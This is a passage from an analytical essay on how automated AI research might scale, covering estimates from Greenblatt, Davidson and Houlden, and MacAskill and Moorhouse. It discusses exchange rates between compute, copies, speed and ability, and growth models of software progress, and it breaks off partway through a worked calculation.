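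He claims only that the split is probably achievable, not that it is the best one. All of the gain comes from software, so the 4 billion would run on the same chips as the original million. If the company's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold that year, as the world's did in the year to November 2026, the total would be about 18 billion.

### Other exchange rates

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simpler rule, in which doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. If a company uses the whole gain to run more copies, a millionfold increase gives a million times as many, and Greenblatt's million worker-equivalents become a trillion. They cite falling prices as evidence for the rule. In late 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, the same number from a faster and better model cost about $0.04. They put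 the fall at tenfold each year, and effective training compute had grown at about the same rate.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the growth in effective training compute came from companies buying more chips, and prices also fall when profit margins shrink. A more direct estimate starts from the compute that a training run needs, which is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data. Developers do best when they increase both together. Suppose a new method reaches the old level of ability with a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps the usual balance, the new model is half the size, is trained on half the data, and needs half as much compute to run. If the entire saving comes from size, the model is a quarter as large and needs a quarter as much compute to run. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate that a fourfold gain in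 training efficiency allows between two and four times as many copies.

Over six orders of magnitude, that range runs from a thousandfold to a millionfold, with MacAskill and Moorhouse's rule at the top. Their rule may still not be too generous overall, since developers have other ways to make models cheaper to run, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or reusing earlier calculations when an agent rereads the same text.

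Davidson and Houlden's main estimate is much higher. They argue that a company would rather use a gain in training efficiency to build a better model than to run more copies of the old one, so they estimate how many extra copies would be as useful as the better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is as useful as 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They use two, so a millionfold gain, which is about 20 doublings, would be worth 40 doublings of copies, or a factor of about a trillion. Using 1.7 gives a factor of about 17 billion, and using 2.5 gives about a quadrillion.

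| Exchange rate | Where the gain goes | Increase over six orders | One million worker-equivalents become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, copies only, low end | Copies | 1,000-fold | 1 billion |
| Greenblatt | Copies and speed, with ability counted separately | 4,000-fold | 4 billion, each more able |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Copies | 1 million-fold | 1 trillion |
| Davidson and Houlden, main estimate | Everything, expressed as copies | 1 trillion-fold | 1 quintillion |

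The last row gives a quintillion AI researchers, a number no one expects to see. It is so large mainly because an extra copy adds so little in Davidson and Houlden's model. Under their median assumptions, doubling the number of copies speeds up software progress by only 23%, because copies get in one another's way and must share the same computers for experiments. Any improvement that raises the pace by 23% therefore counts as a doubling of the workforce. Forty of these doublings multiply the workforce about a trillionfold, but the effect on progress is far smaller.

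The 1.7 and the 2.5 also come from small models and from differences between people, and nobody knows whether either would hold for 20 doublings in a row. The estimate could be 17 billion or a quadrillion, a range too wide to be much use as a headcount.

To describe a millionfold gain, Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's conversion instead of their own. Their 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed become 30 million far more capable AIs at 120 times human speed, or 3.6 billion worker-equivalents. Greenblatt's rate is a guess, but it is the right choice for this question because it treats the number of AIs, their speed and their ability separately, so a reader who disagrees with one estimate can change it without changing the others.

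### Is AI effort growing 600 times faster than human effort?

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to match the contribution of all AI systems doing research. Falling running costs raise this number tenfold a year and additional chips raise it 2.5-fold, so they conclude that research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. Better techniques after pretraining might triple this to 75-fold. They consider even 75-fold low, because it leaves out improvements in the AI researchers' abilities. At 25-fold a year, research effort would grow a millionfold in a little over four years.

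Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In their tables, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing at least 600 times faster. Growing 25-fold in a year is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%.

The trouble is that percentages of compounding quantities depend on the period. Over a month, the same two growth rates are 30.8% and 0.33%, and AI effort grows 94 times faster. Over a decade, it grows about 200 trillion times faster. Nothing about the world has changed between these figures. Logarithmic growth rates avoid the problem, because they stay in the same proportion over any period:

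ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.22 / 0.039 ≈ 82

Human research effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks, so AI effort doubles 82 times as often.

| MacAskill and Moorhouse's case | Growth per year | Their ratio to human growth | Ratio of logarithmic growth rates | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 25-fold | 600 | 82 | 11 weeks |
| Next decade, no software feedback loop | 12-fold | 300 | 63 | 15 weeks |
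| Next decade, with a feedback loop | 50-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 9 weeks |
| Decade after matching human effort, conservative | 5-fold | 100 | 41 | 22 weeks |
| Decade after matching human effort, aggressive | 25-fold | 600 | 82 | 11 weeks |

The correction shrinks the differences between the cases. After AI effort matches human effort, the aggressive case would seem six times as fast as the conservative one if we compared only their ratios, but with the correction its doublings come just twice as often.

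MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument still holds, since it only requires AI effort to grow much faster than human effort, and 82 times as fast is enough. At 25-fold a year, an AI workforce worth 1% of the world's researchers would overtake them in about 17 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how much technological progress such a workforce would produce, which requires further assumptions. The 25-fold growth rate depends on the rule that gains in training efficiency increase the number of copies one for one. If a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubled the number of copies, the tenfold yearly gain would shrink to about 3.2-fold, and AI effort would grow about eightfold a year.

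### Why speed and numbers are not interchangeable

The number of worker-equivalents is the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a human, so 4 billion worker-equivalents could be 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed or 4 billion copies running at human speed. These two workforces would not get the same things done.

If a problem needs ten years of consecutive thought because each step depends on the one before, four billion people working at ordinary speed would still need ten years to solve it. One of Greenblatt's copies would need about five months at the start of the year and about five weeks at the end of it, even without his factor for coordination. Much research is partly sequential in this way. A mathematician can't use a lemma before someone has proved it, and researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

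Large groups also have to coordinate. Among 20,000 researchers there are about 200 million possible pairs, and among a million there are 500 billion. Organisations can't have everyone talk to everyone, so they add managers, meetings and written reports, and people still don't hear about work that would have helped them. They also repeat one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Copies of a single model might be especially prone to this, because they may well have the same ideas and try the same things first.

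Davidson and Houlden account for the loss from working in parallel by raising the number of workers to the power of 0.6, so a thousandfold increase in copies counts as only a 63-fold increase in labour. They count gains in speed in full. They then allow for the limited computing power available for experiments, which reduces the benefit of both extra workers and extra speed. With both adjustments, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while making the same researchers 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, even though the two changes nominally add the same amount of labour.

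The 0.6 may be too pessimistic for AI. Aschenbrenner points out that a company has to train and brief only one automated researcher before copying it, whereas 100 million new human employees would each need training. Copies might also share what they have learned without first putting it into words. But nobody has managed a research organisation with 20 million members, whether human or AI.

Companies can make each agent faster by running fewer of them on the chips they already have. When a system serves more agents at once, it produces more tokens per second in total but fewer for each agent. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can support at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second each. By Aschenbrenner's yardstick, these speeds are 12, 36 and 108 times that of human thought.

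Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one that runs k² times as fast. To make Greenblatt's starting workforce four times as fast (k = 2), the company would have to give up seven of every eight copies. It would be left with 2,500 copies at 200 times human speed, or half as much labour as before. That could still be worthwhile for work with long chains of dependent steps.

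Aschenbrenner's example understates the labour lost by trading copies for speed. He starts with 100 million human-equivalents at five times human speed and, taking k as about 5, ends with a million researchers at about 100 times human speed. But 100 million human-equivalents at five times human speed are 20 million copies. Steinhardt's rule would turn those into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed. That is 20 million human-equivalents, so the company would lose four-fifths of its labour.

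In Greenblatt's six steps, speed rises only fourfold while the number of copies rises a thousandfold. Most of the added labour therefore comes from extra copies, which lose more to duplication and coordination than extra speed does. Extra speed also has a drawback, because the rest of the world doesn't speed up with it. If a researcher thinks 200 times as fast as a person, an hour spent waiting for an experiment is time in which it could have done 200 hours of human thinking.

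## How much more able than the best humans would they be?

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt splits each tenfold gain in effective compute between making AI workers more able, faster and more numerous. One AI can think three times as fast as another, but it is unclear what being three times as good at mathematics would mean, so he measures ability by how rare it would be among humans. He offers two scales, which give results that differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ after effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude.

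### Ranks and standard deviations

The simpler scale is rank within a profession. A software engineer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best has improved tenfold in rank. Greenblatt supposes that each tenfold gain in effective compute improves an AI worker's rank 20-fold, in addition to providing extra copies and speed. Six such gains would improve rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which he rounds up to eight orders of magnitude.

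Some of that only brings the AI level with the best human. At full automation, Greenblatt expects AI to match the 10th-best human AI researcher and, after some time to adapt, perhaps the 100th-best person in similar professions. Going from 100th to first takes two orders of magnitude in rank, which leaves six. He explains these by imagining many Earths, each with its own population of professionals. An AI six orders above the best human is as good as the best person from a million Earths. In AI research, where it starts at 10th and needs only one order to reach first, it would be as good as the best person from ten million.

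Greenblatt's other scale uses standard deviations (SDs) and assumes that ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%. He estimates that each tenfold gain adds about 1.2 SDs, by which he means a bit more than 1, with huge error bars. Six tenfold gains would add about 7.2 SDs. The AI starts about half an SD below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below in other fields, so it would end about 6 SDs above the best human.

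The table shows how rare such people would be, for a profession with two million members.

| SDs above the median | One person in | In a field of two million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,000,000th best |
| 1 | 6 | 320,000th best |
| 2 | 44 | 45,000th best |
| 3 | 740 | 2,700th best |
| 4 | 32,000 | 63rd best |
| 5 | 3.5 million | Best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | 1 billion | Best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | 780 billion | Best of 400,000 Earths |
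| 9 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Best of 4 × 10¹² Earths |
| 11 | 5 × 10²⁷ | Best of 3 × 10²¹ Earths |

The best human in the field is about 5 SDs above the median, so Greenblatt's AI ends at about 11 SDs above the median. The rank scale ends at the best person from a million Earths, who is only 7.1 SDs above the median, or about 2 SDs above the best human.

The rank and SD scales diverge because, in a normal distribution, each additional SD above the median multiplies a person's rarity by more than the last. Far from the median, the logarithm of rarity grows with the square of the distance. Going from 5 to 6 SDs makes a person about 290 times rarer, and going from 10 to 11 makes them 40,000 times rarer. On the rank scale, every tenfold gain in effective compute makes the AI 20 times rarer, however good it already is. In SDs, the improvement shrinks from about 0.7 for the first tenfold gain to 0.4 for the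 last.

Greenblatt prefers the SD scale, mainly because of the board game Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ operations would be three to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no human from any number of Earths could match it. The rank scale, on which each step of progress multiplies the number of Earths by 20, rises too slowly to fit that guess. He trusts ranks more near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to cross that part than a steady rate in SDs would predict.

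### How many SDs does a tenfold gain buy?

Greenblatt's first evidence comes from exams that people also take. He converted the percentiles of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, into SDs and compared them. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (a graduate admission test), 1.4 on its verbal part and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimates that the models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute, so a tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 was close to the maximum score on some of this material, so the results may understate its lead. The SDs are also relative to everyone who sits the exam, a much broader population than a research profession.

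Greenblatt found much the same with OpenAI's first reasoning models. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 was about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt considers a tenfold increase from o1-preview to o1 plausible but not certain. OpenAI used this compute for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so the result may not carry over to subjects it didn't train the models on.

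We can check the Codeforces comparison against human ratings. According to *CodeElo* (2025), the median rating is a little under 1,088 and the 84th percentile is 1,462, so the first SD above the median is nearly 380 points. These percentiles cover everyone with a public rating, including beginners. By the end of this series, o3 ranked among the best human contestants in the world, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), although the very best still solved more problems.

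Comparing human brains gives a much higher figure. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher. A brain ten times as large is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which at 0.3 SDs each add up to 6 SDs of IQ. But ten times the training compute usually goes into a model only about three times as large, which halves the gain to 3 SDs. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron. Greenblatt gives 5 SDs for an intermediate version of that assumption, though his own inputs come to about 4. His overall range is 2 to 6 SDs.

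This is weak evidence about AI. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do both too, so brain size probably doesn't explain all of the correlation. The calculation also extends a relationship found among ordinary human brains to a brain ten times as large. Greenblatt gives the calculation little weight, but it is one reason he chose 1.2 instead of 1. He expects AI to move closer to the brain's steeper curve once it is well beyond human level.

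His last piece of evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go players have Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program rose from about 2,400, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. That is a gain of 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the compute, or around 4 SDs for a tenfold increase.

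Greenblatt read these numbers off a published graph and distrusts them. He had no comparison between separate training runs that each made the best use of their compute. A single run can make progress look too fast, since a program often improves sharply late in training. The final, stronger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. The program also searches through possible moves while it plays, and he thinks the figure might be closer to 1 without that search.

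Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made that comparison for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 programs with a successor to AlphaGo Zero's method, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had the versions play one another. He took the best rating at each level of compute. On every board size he tried, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play became perfect. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time.

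AlphaGo Zero's curve is more than seven times as steep as the Hex curve, at about 3,700 points per tenfold increase. If Go followed the Hex slope, going from 2,400 to 4,000 would take about three orders of magnitude instead of less than half of one, and a tenfold increase would add 0.6 SDs. Nobody has shown that Go follows that slope. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but those games, like Hex, are much simpler than Go. Still, Jones's method is the right one for this question, and it makes 4 SDs look far too high.

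| Evidence | SDs per tenfold gain | SDs over six gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.8–1.2 | 5–7 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | About 1 | 6 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 12–36 |
| AlphaGo Zero's training curve | 2–4 | 12–24 |
| The same Go ratings at Jones's slope for Hex | 0.6 | 4 |

The evidence from language models deserves the most weight, because Greenblatt's forecast is about more progress of the same kind. It supports about 1 SD per tenfold gain, but it comes from five models made by one company, the newest almost two years old.

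Using them is also a problem because GPT-4, though better than GPT-3.5, was far more expensive to run. OpenAI charged about 20 times as much per token for it at release. Greenblatt's AI workers, by contrast, gain 1.2 SDs and triple in number with each tenfold step. A company that gets the tenfold gain from better methods can keep its model the same size and run the same number of copies. To triple the number of copies, it also needs separate discoveries that make models cheaper to run. If the extra copies and speed came out of the same gain, they would use up 3.6 of the six orders of magnitude and leave only 2.4 for ability. At 1.2 SDs each, those would add 2.9 SDs, putting the AI about 2 SDs above the best human in most fields, as on the rank scale.

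Greenblatt also makes an estimate that doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years at the normal pace to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Five years of progress would then cover that distance 2.5 more times. He puts the median employee at 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few at 4.5, so the distance is 3 SDs and the total gain is 7.5. If AI takes three years to cover it instead, the total falls to 5. This is only a partial check on the 7.2, since both estimates start from his estimate of five years of progress in one year.

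Forecasters also use the gap between median and best to define superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is ahead of the company's top human researcher by twice the distance between that person and the median researcher. With Greenblatt's figure of 3 SDs for that distance, the threshold is 6 SDs above the top human, which his AI researchers would narrowly pass. For general superintelligence, an AI must be ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a field of two million people, that threshold is about 10 SDs above the best human, and Greenblatt's AI would fall well short of it.

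### Models against human researchers in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a more relevant comparison between AI and people by measuring part of "research taste", namely choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It set eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts had the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

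The baseline needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to do equally well (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

This puts AI ahead of good specialists, but doesn't show by how many SDs. With 24 experts and eight problems, the baseline for each problem is on average the best of three people. If the experts' ability follows a normal distribution, the best of three is typically only about 0.85 SDs above the average expert. Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed thousands of experts, or the few best in the world, to tell a model at 2 SDs from one at 5.

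The models' ability is also uneven. The humans who did best first measured how much a result varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human submissions didn't either, so 40 chip-hours may be too little compute to invent one.

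Other tests show similar gaps. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement calls in research and engineering by asking models to choose between two options. It counts an answer as correct only if the model makes the right choice whichever option comes first. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work in November 2026. None of them, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

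A single position on the human scale can therefore hide large differences, even within one skill. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned a rating of 1,838 in Codeforces' educational rounds but 1,402 in contests for the top division. By CodeElo's percentiles, the first rating is about 1.5 SDs or more above the median contestant, and the second is about 0.75 SDs above. All the models tested did much worse in rounds that required original observations.

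To fully automate the research, an AI must be able to do every necessary part of it, which limits how weak its weakest necessary skills can be. Greenblatt notes that by then AI might already be radically superhuman at some subtasks. Adding 7 SDs to such uneven abilities would not produce anything like a human who is 6 SDs better than the best, and the AI's weakest necessary skill might still determine how fast the research goes.

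### Beyond the human range

No human is 11 SDs above the median at anything. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the most extreme of 100 billion draws from a normal distribution is about 6.7 SDs from the median. Greenblatt thinks that, without aggressive genetic engineering, the brain's physical limits cap human variation somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs, so more Earths would not produce anyone more able than that. He uses the 10²¹ Earths to extend the curve past this limit, assuming that whatever makes some people more able than others can increase further in a machine.

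That assumption is hard to test. Designers of IQ tests set their scales so that scores follow a normal curve, and they have too few people at the extremes to check how the scale behaves there. In the middle of the range, we can interpret an extra SD by how many more people someone outperforms, but we can't do this at 11 SDs because nobody scores that high.

Jones's Hex results suggest a reason to take the slower rank scale seriously. In Hex, a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same would be true of a simple lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. The lottery is like choosing the best person from many Earths, and each tenfold increase in compute gives ten times as many draws. Jones says that for now the match between Hex and the lottery can only count as a coincidence.

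Extra ability can also stop being useful. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, Jones's method reached near-perfect play after about three hours on one graphics card, and further training could not improve the result. Chess engines can still improve, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that engines past a certain strength can already beat any human, so further improvement matters only against other engines.

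Research has ceilings of this kind too. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. They repeated some of the experiments to measure how much the results varied by chance, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. A naive guess is that the next score will equal the last. Current models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the limit. A much better forecaster could close the other half, but any further accuracy would require running the experiment.

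For AI research as a whole, Greenblatt sees no sign of such a ceiling among humans. The best researchers at an AI company get far more out of the same computers than the median researcher does, so the returns to ability are still large at the top of the human range. He expects them to continue at least a little beyond that range. But 6 SDs is a larger gap than the one between the median professional and the best, and he accepts that returns could fall off sharply soon after the best human.

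### Linear or exponential?

A constant number of SDs for every tenfold gain means that exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in ability. According to an old argument, this rules out an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of several positions in the debate. On this view, most interesting problems require a search through exponentially many possibilities, so each equal improvement takes many times more computation than the last. The result would be a "fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky also describes an opposing position based on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although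 he admits that this is an oversimplification.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses Elo ratings to show why calling progress "linear" cannot settle how much more able the systems would be. A player's rating is the logarithm of their strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same relationship in Jones's data, where a straight line in Elo is a power law in strength. Six tenfold increases at Jones's slope would add 3,000 points and raise the odds of beating a fixed opponent about 30-million-fold. The same improvement can therefore look like steady progress when measured in Elo and an explosion when measured in odds.

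Overall measures of AI ability also have this problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says there is often little discussion of which scale is natural, or whether any is. On TasteVal, for example, if ability is measured by how much compute a model needs to match the experts, the best models have improved 16-fold a year since December 2025, up from less than twofold a year before. Their final scores have improved about 1.8-fold a year since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The difference makes sense if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the experts' final score much sooner.

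Placing a worker "6 SDs above the best human" on a scale of ability doesn't establish how much more that worker would achieve. In a field where each SD multiplies a researcher's output, each additional SD adds more output than the last. Where ability is already close to a ceiling, the same 6 SDs might change very little.

Ord also warns that effective compute could grow without limit while the ability people care about does not. In his example, a system makes mistakes less and less often. The average time between its mistakes could rise to infinity, but its accuracy would only have reached 100%. Similarly, unlimited effective compute would solve many problems without necessarily making AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord thinks performance might level off, even below human level, on tasks where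 there is no clean way to score answers automatically.

He lists other limits that more compute would not remove. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. Training data also lack much of what people know but have never put into words.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of the checking problem. For four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method from the model, which had to decide for itself what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline's efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. Both models lost a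 similar proportion of their efficiency, so there is no sign that AI is improving more slowly at work without a visible score. However, these tasks still had a correct scoring method that Jaffe and Sherburn could apply afterwards, which much of research lacks.

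## Could automated AI research produce six orders of magnitude in a year?

Six orders of magnitude amount to five years of AI progress at Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold a year, or six years at the tenfold rate that Davidson and Houlden use. Davidson and Houlden credit half of recent progress to better software and half to more computing power. To make that much progress in one year with a fixed stock of chips, a company would therefore have to improve its software at 10 to 12 times the recent pace. If its computing power kept growing at the old rate, that growth would supply half a year of the progress, and software would have to improve at 9 to 11 times the recent pace.

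Whether automated AI research could increase effective compute by six orders of magnitude in a year depends on how much automation speeds up research on the first day, and on whether the pace then rises or falls.

### The growth model

Most forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The other two letters stand for the two factors that limit research.

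- λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 16%, unless the company adds researchers.

While humans do the research, E doesn't depend on A, and a fixed staff would make slower and slower progress. Full automation changes this. Software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

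growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. Forecasters write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Counting doublings gives the same result. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose there is no crowding and r is 1. The next doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last one, but the company now has twice as many researchers, so the doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research and 71% as long. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long.

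Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about today's pace, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The example leaves out any jump in pace at full automation, so the gain in the first year is only 13-fold.

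The λ of 1.40 in this example is suspect because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ has a large effect on how sharply it does.

The other problem appears if the example continues. Software reaches a millionfold gain about six weeks after the ninth doubling, and the gain becomes infinite within three days of that. A real gain cannot be infinite, so something missing from the equation has to stop the process, and a forecast depends on what that is and how soon it takes effect.

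### How large is r?

No one has measured r for a company that has automated its research. Davidson and Houlden, in their Forethought paper, start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjust it five times.

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Measured in computer vision | 1.4 |
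| Multiply by 2 | A better model is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The measurement leaves out improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Reduce to 3 | Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger machines, which open up new and easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Earlier AI and human researchers will have used up easy ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

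The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI found nine months. OpenAI found 16 months, but it measured progress at a fixed level of performance, which excludes gains from methods that only help larger systems.

The result is just above the threshold, and each step involves a good deal of judgement. Without the 1.45 for later training, for example, the result would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down after automation. To allow for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden give a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 58% probability that r is above 1. They also get an r of 1 to 2 from a separate estimate that counts only improvements in how efficiently a model runs, which avoids having to judge how many copies a better model is worth.

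For the three areas behind Chan and colleagues' example, the central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. The estimates measure research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, so they depend on how the field is defined. They also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power, which would make r too high. But most of the estimates leave out progress after pretraining, and including it would raise r.

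The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that any such loop can keep going. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields still fell by 15%. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining problems are harder for any researcher. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

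The growth model already includes this effect, as β. Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided that research labour grows faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson make this reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every eight months for language models, and every four months for programs that play Go. They also cite a less encouraging survey of computer algorithms in general, which found that close to half of algorithm families had hardly improved in decades on problems with very large datasets.

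One of Thorstad's own examples supports the reply. He points out that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in all, because the industry did about 18 times as much research. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. If every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the research effort, chips would have improved faster and faster despite the fall in productivity. This value of r somewhat overstates the effect of research labour alone, since the 18-fold increase is in spending and includes equipment.

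Thorstad's objection is stronger when it is about how long the returns last. Measurements from one period can't show that r will stay above 1 through many later doublings. He gives the example of a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the data of its day and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed. Any forecast of six orders of magnitude therefore needs an assumption about how r falls.

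### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at a ceiling beyond which software cannot improve. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 years of AI progress beyond full automation, with 11 as the middle value. They admit that r could fall much sooner, or could stay high until software is close to the ceiling.

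Their other main input is the initial speed-up. Thirty AIs for each human researcher, at 30 times human speed, provide 900 times as much labour, and Davidson and Houlden looked in several places for evidence of what this would do to the pace of software progress:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that average out to 10 times as fast. Asked about each source of speed-up separately, they came to 28 times.
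- Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, thought they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the computing power. With some further assumptions, that implies 21 times.
- The growth model gives 15 times, which is 2.8 for the extra researchers multiplied by 5.5 for their speed.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with fewer researchers, much less time to think and the same total compute. Anyone who expects such a company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more and faster researchers to make much more. The comparison supports a large speed-up but doesn't give its size. It also assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which may not be true because a company short of researchers drops its least useful work first.

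Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Nearly all of their evidence supports higher figures, but they chose a cautious one because less capable AI will already have sped up research and taken some of the easy gains by the time automation is complete.

We can work through the loop by hand using their median values. They define a software doubling as an improvement equivalent to running twice as many copies, and they estimate that each doubling has recently taken three months. Four doublings make a year of software progress, and eight make a year of overall AI progress. The ceiling of 11 years of overall AI progress is therefore 88 doublings away.

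1. Divide the recent doubling time, 91 days, by the initial speed-up of 8. The first doubling takes 11.4 days.
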